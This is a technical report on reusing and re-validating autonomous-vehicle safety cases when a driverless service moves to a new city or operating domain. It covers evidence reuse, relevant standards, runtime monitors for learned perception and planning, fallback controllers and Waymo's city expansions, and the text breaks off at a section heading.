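Kelly and McDermid give the example of a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which must respond within 5 seconds. Code analysis gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests took 2.4 seconds. If engineers then find a flaw in the analysis tool, the 2.7-second figure no longer counts, but the claim that the system responds in time can still rest on the tests, with about half the permitted time to spare. Margins and independent kinds of evidence therefore limit how much of the safety case a change affects, although Kelly and McDermid would still rerun the analysis because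 the remaining argument is weaker.

A move to another city changes an assumption near the top of the diagram. If the top claim just assumes "operation in the dry city", everything below inherits that assumption, and the engineer has to re-examine the whole case. The engineer can re-examine less only if each claim lists the city conditions it depends on, such as a certain tyre grip or lane width. Kelly and McDermid found that many safety cases leave such assumptions implicit.

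In *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*, Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid apply similar reasoning to software that moves to a new domain. They call a change *benign* if the claims directly above it still hold, in which case the analysis can stop there. Any other change is a *challenge*, though more evidence may resolve it without new software. They have no clear answer for when many small changes add up to a large one, and they expect their method to fail when a change conflicts with an unstated assumption.

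### Three claims about the robotaxi

The table applies the method to three claims about the invented robotaxi.

| Claim | Evidence from the dry city | Main assumption | Decision for the second city |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can stop in the required distance | Bench tests of brake pressure and response time | Temperature and number of stops within the tested range | Stands if the range still fits |
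| | Track tests on dry and wet asphalt | Grip similar to that on the track | Supplement with tests on local surfaces |
| It detects pedestrians in time | Tests of camera resolution and frame rate | Clean lens | Stands, with a supplement for the lens cleaner |
| | Detection rate on local recordings | Similar people, clothing, light and backgrounds | Falls as an estimate for the new city |
| | Simulated pedestrians | Simulator reproduces the relevant conditions | Supplement with a comparison to local recordings |
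| It obeys traffic rules | Legal review | Same rules | Falls wherever the rules differ |
| | A driving test for each rule | Same rule, recognisable signs, unchanged planner | Decide rule by rule |

The braking hardware is the same in both cities, but the roads differ. Ignoring reaction time, the stopping distance is v² ÷ 2μg, where v is the speed, μ the grip between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. With assumed grip values of 0.7 on dry asphalt, 0.5 on wet asphalt and 0.3 on wet cobbles, a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20, 28 and 47 m to stop. Software that calculates a safe following distance also needs a grip value. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, points out that the maximum braking force in such a calculation is much lower in snow than in clear weather.

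Tracing the grip assumption also reveals a weakness in the robotaxi's ODD. The car's speed limit is 40 km/h in rain but returns to 60 km/h as soon as the rain stops, while the road is still wet. This seldom mattered in the dry city but could matter almost daily in the second. The simplest fix is to apply the 40 km/h limit to all wet roads, which reduces the stopping distance on wet asphalt from 28 to 13 m.

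Suppose the software may miss at most 1% of pedestrians at a distance of 30 m, and it missed 0.3% in the dry city. The claim holds in the new city only if the miss rate rises by no more than 0.7 percentage points, and the old recordings cannot show how much it will rise. A modest amount of local test data might be enough to support the claim. By the formula for failure-free tests, 299 local pedestrians without a miss would support the 1% limit with 95% confidence. Separate claims for day and night, in dry weather and rain, would take four times as many pedestrians.

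If the developer retrains the detector on pictures of wet streets, the old results come from a different network. The developer can keep the test recordings and track procedures but has to run them again. For hand-written code, Fenelon and colleagues explain that most earlier tests still count if engineers change one stored temperature limit and every other bit of the compiled program stays the same. But changing the limit from 127 to 128 could lead the compiler to produce different instructions, which would require further tests. Engineers can't assume that any of a network's behavior is unchanged after retraining, because altering a few parameters can affect every output. For example, SparseDrive's path errors in Singapore changed after Fang and colleagues adjusted a tiny fraction of its parameters.

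A new city's traffic rules change the requirement itself. If engineers wrote the rules into the planner, they can compare the two cities' lists and keep many of the test results for the rules that both share, provided the car recognises the local signs. A planner that learned from human drivers, like the one Wang and colleagues moved from Singapore to Boston, has no list of rules to compare, so the developer has to test its behaviour for each local rule. After retraining, that includes the rules both cities share.

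### Linking the surroundings to the safety work

Engineers can trace a change through the safety case faster if a computer stores the links. Fraunhofer IESE's *Cross-Domain Safety Analysis to Support ODD Expansion for Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a model that links each element of the surroundings to the hazard analyses, fault trees and safety requirements that depend on it. When an engineer adds or changes an element, an algorithm lists the linked items for review.

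The German institute intends the model for developers who start with a small ODD and expand it, take a system from Japan to Europe, or move a transport vehicle from a warehouse to public roads. In the warehouse case, the applicable standards change along with the surroundings. The model compares such different places using abstract concepts such as "Humans at Risk", which could cover both warehouse workers and pedestrians. An engineer can then see that an existing safety requirement addresses the same kind of hazard in the new setting.

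The abstraction helps engineers find relevant requirements, but it does not justify keeping the test results. A detector that recognises warehouse staff in reflective vests may miss a child in a dark coat, although both are humans at risk. The algorithm also follows only links that somebody has entered, so it will miss associations that exist only in what a network has learned, such as one between a particular row of house fronts and a bend in the road. Fraunhofer IESE has tried its methods with car and machinery companies, but gives no figures for how much work the methods saved or how many effects they missed.

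### Modular and continuously updated cases

A developer can also divide the safety case into modules. *Agile safety case for vehicle trial operations* (Myklebust, Stålhane and Wu, 2022) describes a vehicle's case that refers to separate cases or certificates for its subsystems. Each supplier passes on *safety-related application conditions*, rules that users must follow for the subsystem to be safe. The supplier states the hazard behind each condition and who has to comply. For example, a camera supplier might require a clean lens and a temperature above −20°C. If the robotaxi meets both conditions in the second city, its operator does not have to reopen the supplier's evidence.

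Modules are easiest to keep when the domain grows in small steps. But Myklebust and colleagues had seen trial operators move to new test sites rather than extend a route gradually. Such a move can change many assumptions at once.

Some of those assumptions concern how the service is run. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, points out that an ODD does not cover things like how trips begin or what remote assistants do. A second city might have different working practices or a remote team that does not know the local signs. Exponent recommends recording such assumptions in a separate *concept of operations*. It also warns that assessors may have to re-evaluate a new safety case broadly if its links to earlier work are unclear.

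*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) derives a process for building and updating the safety argument from six requirements. Developers start with a general pattern that is not tied to one vehicle or place, then fill in the details, remove what does not apply and add missing claims. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba et al., 2025) provides one such pattern, whose structure is also derived from explicit requirements. For a second city, a developer could return to the general pattern and fill it in again, which would make it less likely that they carry over an assumption about the first city without noticing.

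One example is an automated lorry that must stop safely when it leaves its operational design domain (ODD), for instance in heavy snow. The general safety-case pattern includes claims that the lorry measures the conditions correctly and recognises when it has left the ODD, but no claim that it then carries out the stopping manoeuvre. Developers have to add that claim to the lorry's safety case and should also correct the pattern for later projects.

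After deployment, developers monitor *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can show that a claim is false. For the lorry, one indicator is the share of snowfalls it fails to detect. If the share is too high, the developers look for the cause and may restrict the ODD, change the sensors or revise the threshold. Wagner and Carlan propose *live* safety cases, in which software links claims to the latest evidence and identifies the claims that a change affects. They concede that the indicators provide little confidence at the start of deployment, when operators have little data. The same is true at the start of service in each new city. Some indicators also need data from an outside source, because the lorry cannot count the snowfalls it fails to detect.

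### Requirements and guidance in the standards

Engineering standards address reuse and change in several places, some more forcefully than others. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600, covers safety arguments for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Wagner and Carlan report that it emphasises analysing how system changes affect the safety case. Under a note in the standard, a safety case that does not cover disorderly surroundings, such as a fire scene with hoses, debris and a crowd in the street, must expressly exclude them. UL Standards & Engagement calls the requirements necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects design teams to add items that matter in their own ODD.

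Part 8 of ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic failures in road vehicles, sets requirements for change management. The draft of its next edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, has developers who alter an existing system tailor the safety work to the alteration. Part 8 also covers *proven-in-use* arguments, which rely on field data from a component already in service. Such an argument could suit a brake controller that moves to a similar climate, but the field data are weaker evidence if the new domain places different demands on the controller. The standard excludes nominal performance, so it does not cover the robotaxi missing a pedestrian while all its electronics work as designed.

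Suppliers can also develop a *safety element out of context*, a component designed for assumed conditions instead of for a particular vehicle. The vehicle's developer then has to confirm that the assumptions hold, and confirm it again after a change of domain. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* explains this approach. Wagner and Carlan write that Part 10 "mandates" a plan for maintaining the safety case, but the passage is better read as advice because Part 10 consists of guidelines.

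A separate specification, PAS 8926, covers software that was not developed under ISO 26262. Its draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2023), calls for an impact analysis that considers how uncertain the software's development history is and how complex the software is, meaning how difficult it is to understand and verify. A note allows organisations to set an upper limit beyond which they should not reuse software. Almost any such limit would probably exclude a large neural network.

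IEC 61508 is a cross-industry standard for electronic safety systems. IEC is adding requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) to the software part of the third edition. It has also revised the annex on proven-in-use arguments.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate specification or performance, such as missing a pedestrian even though the electronics are working. ISO describes it as an argument framework with guidance on design, testing and operation, though Loba and colleagues read it as requiring developers to have a way of updating a system in the field. Its 2021 draft discusses how to reduce validation testing and what machine learning implies, but both discussions are in annexes that are only informative.

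Loba and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to AI in road vehicles, treats the safety argument as work that continues throughout the system's life and includes a warning that certain operating conditions can affect the argument's validity. They also cite ISO/TS 5083, the specification for automated driving systems, as support for structured arguments and for designing safety in from the start.

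| Standard | Current edition | Revision | Force of the passages on reuse and change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | | Requirements, with open-ended lists of prompts |
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Ballot on the draft of Part 8 opened on 14 October 2026 | Requirements in Part 8, guidance in Part 10 |
| IEC 61508 | Second, 2010 | Voting on Part 7 closed in November 2026 | New requirements on regression testing in the third edition |
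| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Working draft in July 2026 | Framework and guidance; informative annexes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | | Guidance on the argument for AI components |
| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | | Technical specification, not a full standard |

The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. The requirements bind only developers who claim to conform or must conform under a law or contract. They also leave much of the method unspecified. Fraunhofer IESE found no established way to model an ODD for safety engineering, and no guidance on how detailed it should be.

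### Why evidence about learned components is hard to keep

A developer that replaces the robotaxi's perception network can keep the old tests of its planner under two conditions. The interface has to be stable, meaning that the planner receives the same kind of information as before, with errors of similar kinds and sizes. Failures also have to be separable, meaning that engineers can trace each one to a component and test that component alone.

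Fenelon and colleagues use a notation that fits this task. It records how input faults lead to output faults in each software module, and it distinguishes a missing value from a subtly wrong one. For example, perception might miss a pedestrian or report a position that is off by half a metre. If earlier tests showed that the planner copes with position errors of up to half a metre, and the new network's errors stay within that limit in the second city, those tests remain valid.

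A learned planner can break this arrangement even when the data format stays the same. If the old network tended to place pedestrians too close to the car, a planner trained on its output may have learned to leave less room than it should. Switching to a more accurate network would then make the vehicle less safe, because it would pass too close to pedestrians.

In an end-to-end model, perception and planning exchange internal numbers instead of a list of objects, and retraining can change what those numbers represent. The draft of ISO 21448 has separate clauses for verifying sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system. A developer using an end-to-end model can still test actuation (the brakes and steering) separately, but not sensing and planning.

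Some end-to-end models also output detected objects or a map, which developers can check. But a correct map does not prove that the planned path depends on it. DiffusionDrive, for instance, still relied on familiar streets when Poh and colleagues trained it without map-drawing.

### Whole-vehicle tests and extra safeguards

A developer can argue that tests of the whole vehicle can replace evidence about its parts, because the safety case concerns the vehicle. This is sound in principle. If the robotaxi drives safely through a large and representative set of scenarios in the second city, it does not matter how its software divides tasks among its components.

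The drawback is that the argument becomes almost entirely statistical. Fenelon and colleagues call this a *black-box* case and warn that a different mix of demands can invalidate it, even if the software stays the same. As calculated earlier, a strict limit requires many new scenarios, and an old record may do little to reduce that number. Retraining during the test campaign changes the software again. Engineers also can't tell from a failed test of the whole vehicle which part to repair, though they can still exclude the conditions in which the vehicle failed.

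Wagner and Carlan accept that no developer can collect enough crash data before deployment. Their framework relies on validation, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and feedback from the road. That is a reasonable basis for a small, cautious launch. But rigorous work in the old city does not show how a network will respond to the new one, and feedback from the road comes only after launch.

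The safety case can rely more on layered safeguards. For example, the developer might add a simple, hand-written emergency braking function that uses radar and does not depend on the learned model. Engineers can state the function's assumptions and check whether they hold in the second city. Kelly and McDermid also recommend independent safety mechanisms, because they make a safety argument less vulnerable to a single change.

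The independence itself has to survive the move, however. Suppose the main software and the emergency brake each fail in 1 of 1,000 dangerous encounters in dry weather and 1 of 100 in rain, and that their failures are independent within each kind of weather. (The numbers are invented.)

| Share of encounters in rain | Average failure rate of each layer | Both layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 per 1,000 | 3 per million |
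| 30% | 3.7 per 1,000 | 31 per million |

The failure rate of each layer roughly triples, but joint failures become ten times as common, because rain weakens both layers at once. Multiplying the two layers' average failure rates for the rainy city would give a joint failure rate of only 14 per million. The developer therefore has to test the layers together in the new city's difficult conditions, or choose a second sensor that rain hardly affects.

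A safeguard supports some claims better than others. The emergency brake can support part of the claim about pedestrians, provided it does not brake so often for people beside narrow lanes that other cars hit the robotaxi. It adds little support for the claim about traffic rules, since it cannot choose the correct lane or give way to a tram coming from the side. It offers no independent support for the claim about stopping distance, because it uses the same brakes and tyres on the same wet road.

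## Can a vehicle detect that it has left the conditions it was validated for?

A developer can add a *runtime monitor*, which checks conditions, inputs or the model's behaviour during operation and can trigger a safe response. Monitors work best for departures that a sensor can measure, such as rain above a limit. They are much less reliable at detecting that the model is making more errors on a street that looks ordinary. In a recent test on runway images, three monitors together caught about half of a model's errors but also rejected 39% of its correct results. A monitor tuned in one city may miss more errors in another, so the operator has to test it there too.

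### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by what they examine.

An *ODD monitor* checks whether the vehicle is within its declared operating conditions. It can be a list of rules that compare sensor readings with fixed limits. For instance, if the robotaxi's rain sensor reads 3 mm/h and the limit is 2.5 mm/h, the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers can verify such rules by conventional methods, but the monitor needs a sensor for every condition and can't check a condition nobody listed.

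An *out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor* flags inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues use a simple version that measures four properties of each training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It fits a curve to the distribution of each property and marks the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. If any property of a new image falls in these extremes, the monitor rejects the image before the model processes it. The monitor would reject an image of a very dark street, but it could miss unfamiliar traffic lights if all four properties of the image were ordinary.

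An *out-of-model-scope monitor* checks for signs that the model itself is failing. The version in the study uses the numbers the network's last layer produces for each detected object. During setup, it keeps the numbers from correct detections, groups similar ones, and fits the smallest box around each group, which sets a permitted range for each number. In operation, it raises an alarm when a detection's numbers fall outside all the boxes.

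Because "ODD" and "OOD" are easy to confuse, the three are called condition, input and model monitors below.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples of the gaps that a vehicle's monitors have to cover. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that was in the training data, and checking the image against the ODD or the training data would not reveal that problem.

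### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Input monitors rely on the assumption that a network does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows exceptions in both directions. When the test pictures for an image classifier were brightened in three steps, its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every picture from the first step as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for each error. The network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 pictures it was trained on.

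Guérin and colleagues then calculated how many of a network's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch, using 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks for each. The detector did best on images of classes the network had never learned, because every answer about them was bound to be wrong. Even then, it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, since the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or designed to deceive the network.

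Real detectors are far from perfect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and lorries, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, so its internal numbers for the two overlapped heavily. A common monitor based on those numbers achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that the monitor rates a random unfamiliar picture as more suspicious than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features that best revealed one kind of unfamiliar image worked poorly for other kinds, so a monitor that detects snow may fail to detect unfamiliar house fronts.

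*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different check for a similar problem. A model can answer confidently about a valid-looking image even when the model's internal features for the relevant content are missing. The proposed monitor would discard the answer whenever those features are absent.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested all three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The declared conditions include clear daylight, distinctive markings, a fully visible runway, and an aircraft position and attitude within a *landing cone*:

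| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

The condition monitor checked only the cone, because the images came without weather data.

The training pictures came from LARD, a public collection of synthetic landing images. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 pictures (64%) lay inside the cone, so even training data made for this task can differ considerably from a model's declared ODD. An input monitor fitted to all the pictures would have treated some views outside the ODD as familiar. Dario and colleagues removed the pictures outside the cone, trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others.

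The monitors ran in series. Each image had to pass the condition monitor and then the input monitor before it reached the network, and the model monitor checked the result. The test set contained 2,212 images of 79 additional runways. A result counted as an error if the network missed the runway or reported a false one. A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the reported and true outlines was at least 70% of their combined area.

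The study uses three measures, each a share of all test images. *Safety gain* is the share of images with errors that the monitor rejects, *residual hazard* is the share with errors that it accepts, and *availability cost* is the share with correct results that it rejects. The last column below is calculated from the first and third.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Alarms that were justified |
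|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | |
| Condition | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Condition and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Condition and model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Input and model | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Two of the three monitors were hardly better than rejecting images at random, as the last column shows. The network was wrong on 20.2% of all images, so about 20% of random alarms would be justified. The condition monitor reached 22% and the input monitor 21%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because the gains nearly add up, but random rejections would add up in much the same way. All three monitors together rejected 41% of the images, and the network was still wrong on 17.7% of those they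 accepted.

The condition monitor still has a purpose. The network happened to do almost as well outside the cone as inside it, but its developer could not have relied on that in advance.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the test images with extra brightness, defocus, frosted blur, fog or random noise, each at three strengths, which gave 15 corruptions. The recorded aircraft positions stayed the same, so only the input and model monitors could react. Some of the results, again as shares of all images, were:

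| Corruption | Errors without monitors | Input monitor: errors let through | Input monitor: correct results rejected | Model monitor: errors let through | Both: errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, weak | 28.1% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 21.5% | 3.3% |
| Defocus, medium | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 0% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 0.9% |
| Noise, strong | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 0% |
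| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 27.5% |

Under medium defocus and strong noise, the input monitor let no errors through because it rejected every image. Under strong fog, it rejected 94% of the images the network handled correctly.

Frosted blur is more troubling because at medium strength it almost doubled the network's error rate, yet the input monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as without blur. The blur apparently changed the four measured properties too little to trigger more alarms. Even with both monitors running, 71% of the errors went undetected. A new city could have the same effect if its streets cause the network to make more errors without changing the overall look of the images.

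The model monitor performed poorly under most corruptions, and in strong noise it missed 94% of the errors. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the monitor's dependence on the network, which the noise also disrupts. The monitor also checks only detected objects, so it may have nothing to check when the network finds no runway.

They accept the high rejection rates for corrupted images because they consider such conditions rare. That reasoning may not hold in a new domain, since fog that interrupts a service twice a year in one city could interrupt it twice a week in another. They judge availability still too low for safety-critical use with any of the three kinds of monitor.

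### Monitors for driving software

How useful a monitor is on the road depends heavily on what it examines. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested several monitors for VAD, an end-to-end planner, on the nuScenes recordings. They counted a plan as a failure if it averaged more than 2 m from the human driver's path over three seconds, or if it caused a collision that the human's path avoided. By this definition, 31% of the plans failed.

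Two monitors that looked for unusual patterns in the network's image features scored 0.500 and 0.526, about the level of chance. A small network trained on earlier failures scored 0.900, using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. Rejecting the fifth of plans it rated most suspicious cut the failure rate among the rest to 17%. That is a useful reduction, but about 43% of the failures were still among the accepted plans. Many of these failures may have been harmless differences from the human's driving, so the figure is weak evidence about crashes.

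Novelty was more informative for a second network, which draws lane maps. The better of two novelty monitors scored 0.729 for this network, and a monitor trained on the network's own output scored 0.825.

A monitor can also score well overall but poorly in the conditions where most errors occur. In detecting plans that ended more than 10° off the human driver's heading, the trained monitor scored 0.922. But a monitor that received only the driving command, such as an instruction to turn, scored 0.795, because heading errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, where most of these errors occur, every monitor was close to chance. The overall score could therefore fall in a city with more sharp bends, even if the monitor worked exactly as before.

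Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained monitors to recognise images in which an object detector had missed a vehicle or a person. One monitor overlooked 7% of these images in BDD100K, a large and varied collection of driving pictures, but 46% in the smaller KITTI collection. They used the same type of detector for both collections and retrained the detector and the monitor for each. Their own monitor had the lowest miss rate on BDD100K, 3%, but its ranking score there was only 0.72, so it probably achieved this by raising many false alarms.

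The number of failures a monitor misses depends on its alarm threshold as well as its ranking score. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of a robot-control model, recommends setting the threshold on separate data and then measuring false alarms, misses and the time left to react. For a vehicle moved to a new city, the developer would have to take these measurements there, using the threshold set for the original city. Neither of the two driving studies did this.

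### The same monitor in a new domain

If a model errs on a share e of its inputs and the monitor catches a share r of the errors, the share of undetected errors is e × (1 − r). With invented figures for two domains:

| | Model errs on | Monitor catches | Detected errors | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old domain | 5% of inputs | 80% of errors | 4% of inputs | 1% of inputs |
| New domain | 10% of inputs | 60% of errors | 6% of inputs | 4% of inputs |

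The model makes twice as many errors and the monitor misses twice as large a share of them, so undetected errors quadruple. The operator can easily overlook this because justified alarms rise only from 4% to 6% of inputs, which could look as if the monitor is working properly.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, explains that the correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so developers watch for changes in the inputs or predictions as a substitute for measuring accuracy. In the example, the operator could find the 4% only by having people label a sample of local inputs, including inputs that raised no alarm. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 100 errors, enough to estimate the catch rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

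### After the alarm

The vehicle can slow down, ask a remote assistant for help or stop in a minimal risk condition. The best choice depends on the cause. If a dirty lens blurs a road sign, slowing down and cleaning the lens may be enough, but a sign the software has never seen may require a person to read it.

The vehicle can't always wait for the assistant. At 60 km/h, the robotaxi would travel 167 m in the ten seconds an assistant might need to understand the scene. The vehicle has to make itself safe first, and the assistant then mainly helps it get moving again.

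False alarms limit how drastic the automatic response can be. Suppose a monitor checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one good image in 10,000. If every alarm stopped the vehicle, it would stop without cause about every 17 minutes. The developer could require several alarms in a row before the vehicle stops, but waiting half a second for them would add about 8 m to the stopping distance at 60 km/h.

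Stopping can also be unsafe. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that the minimal risk condition relies on the assumptions that less motion means less risk and that the surroundings can adapt to a slow or stationary vehicle. Both are doubtful on a motorway, where other traffic approaches at high speed. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, and a vehicle that has done so should rejoin the traffic or move to the hard shoulder if it can. Depending on the fault, even that may be dangerous, because the vehicle could swerve into a faster lane.

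*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a vehicle can't minimise risk without assessing its surroundings. When the alarm concerns perception, the software that has to find a safe place to stop may be the software that is failing. A developer extending the robotaxi's ODD to motorways would therefore have to test the stopping manoeuvre with impaired cameras as well as working ones.

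### A simpler controller in reserve

In many designs, a simple controller takes over when the learned one approaches a dangerous state. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the best-known arrangement, Simplex. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives. A safe controller does much less, perhaps only braking within the lane, but is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor switches between the two, using a rule that engineers have to design for each application.

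The system has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still bring it back to safety. Engineers therefore work out the controller's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which it can do this. For a controller that only brakes, the region might be every combination of speed and distance to an obstacle from which the vehicle can stop in time.

That region depends on the domain. Suppose engineers verify the braking controller for wet asphalt, where, by the earlier calculation, the robotaxi needs 13 m to stop from 40 km/h. The monitor switches to that controller when an obstacle is 13 m away. On wet cobbles, the robotaxi would need 21 m and would hit the obstacle at about 25 km/h. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but its assumption about grip would be false.

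The engineers could assume the lowest grip everywhere, but the safe controller would then interrupt normal driving more often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, try to reduce such interruptions for mobile robots. Their system builds the safe region from the current context during operation and can switch between several verified controllers. It stayed safe when they introduced faults, and it also protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation. A similar system on the robotaxi would still need a reliable way to tell cobbles from asphalt.

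A verified controller also relies on perception to locate obstacles. If perception misses a pedestrian, that pedestrian will not trigger the monitor to switch controllers or the safe controller to brake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the Simplex approach to perception as well as control. It builds on the principle of using different algorithms or sensors, which are less likely to fail for the same reason.

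Monitors can also check for problems beyond the next few seconds. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that rejects a command if it predicts that the command would make the driving unsafe or the rest of the trip impossible. Such a monitor could stop the robotaxi from turning into a street whose only exit is cobbled, even though the turn itself would be safe.

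### Shrinking the domain

A vehicle with a fault doesn't always have to stop. In *Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, Mut, Sauter and colleagues propose that it switch to a smaller ODD that suits its remaining abilities, and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre only if it finds none. If the brakes weaken, for example, the vehicle could lower its top speed or leave larger gaps. If a fault halved the robotaxi's braking force on dry asphalt, the robotaxi could keep its stopping distance of about 20 m by lowering its top speed from 60 km/h to 42 km/h.

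Mut and colleagues present this as a concept, without an experiment. The developer would need evidence for each reduced ODD, because a vehicle with weak brakes at 42 km/h is a different system from one with fully working brakes at that speed. Slower driving can also create new risks, for instance on a road where everyone else drives at 100 km/h. The vehicle would also have to measure the loss of braking force correctly.

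*Causal risk models* offer a finer adjustment than fixed limits, which would treat 2.4 mm/h of rain as acceptable and 2.6 mm/h as unacceptable regardless of light and speed. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, developed a proof of concept for a car that parks itself:

1. Engineers choose a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian, and identify the events that could lead to it and the conditions that affect them.
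2. They arrange these events in a *fault tree*, which shows whether several causes must occur together or one is enough.
3. They convert the tree into a *Bayesian network*, in which each event has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Experts supply the first values, and simulations or operating data can improve them.
4. During operation, the car enters the current weather, light and speed, and the network calculates how much confidence the object detector deserves.

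Suppose the tables put the chance of missing a pedestrian at 0.1% in dry daylight and 1% on a rainy night. When the sensors detect rain and darkness, the estimated risk rises tenfold and the car can slow down. But if the true chance on a rainy night in another city is 3%, the network will still use 1% until someone corrects the table.

Limits learned from data need checking too. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derived one set of ODD limits from simulated drives. In certain light and fog, one rule permits speeds only up to 43.79 km/h, but another permits speeds above 56.64 km/h if the rain stays below 1.84 cm/h. An engineer would have to resolve that contradiction before a car could use the rules.

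### Monitors as a substitute for validation

For conditions that a sensor can measure, such as heavy rain, a good monitor generally makes much of the validation in a new city unnecessary, because the vehicle will stop where its software doesn't work. The operator then only has to show that the vehicle recognises the limit in time and stops safely.

The argument is much weaker for differences that no sensor measures. Suppose the software alone fails once in 1,000 scenarios, and the operator wants to show fewer than 1 undetected failure in 10,000. The monitor then has to catch at least 90% of the failures. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 failures in the new city, all of them caught. The operator would have to run about 29,000 scenarios to collect them. Testing the vehicle and monitor together against the limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000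 scenarios, so relying on the monitor saves almost no testing.

Engineers could collect failures faster by searching for them in a simulator or by corrupting the images. The measured catch rate would then apply to those failures, which may be easier to detect than the ones on the new streets. In the runway experiment, for instance, the input monitor's catch rate was 100% with strong noise but about 15% with medium frosted blur.

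Hodge and colleagues warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a level of safety, since a system that works 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime safeguards as a complement to testing and verification. In its design, the monitor gets its alarm thresholds from testing and its safety limits from verification. If the developer tested and verified the system only in the old city, those thresholds and limits are fitted to conditions there.

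## How have driverless services extended their domains, and what went wrong?

Waymo has expanded its robotaxi service to more than a dozen American cities using the same procedure each time. People drive the cars first, and then the software drives with a person aboard. After an internal board approves the release, employees ride without a driver, followed by the public. Waymo has not traced any of the recalls described below to expansion into a new city. Its most persistent failures came after it extended service from city streets to freeways, where cars kept entering closed lanes even after a recall meant to stop them. A software update caused a fault in how the cars responded to school buses, which affected cities Waymo already served. Waymo publishes its criteria but not the thresholds for meeting them, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly the procedure tests a new domain.

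### Entering a city

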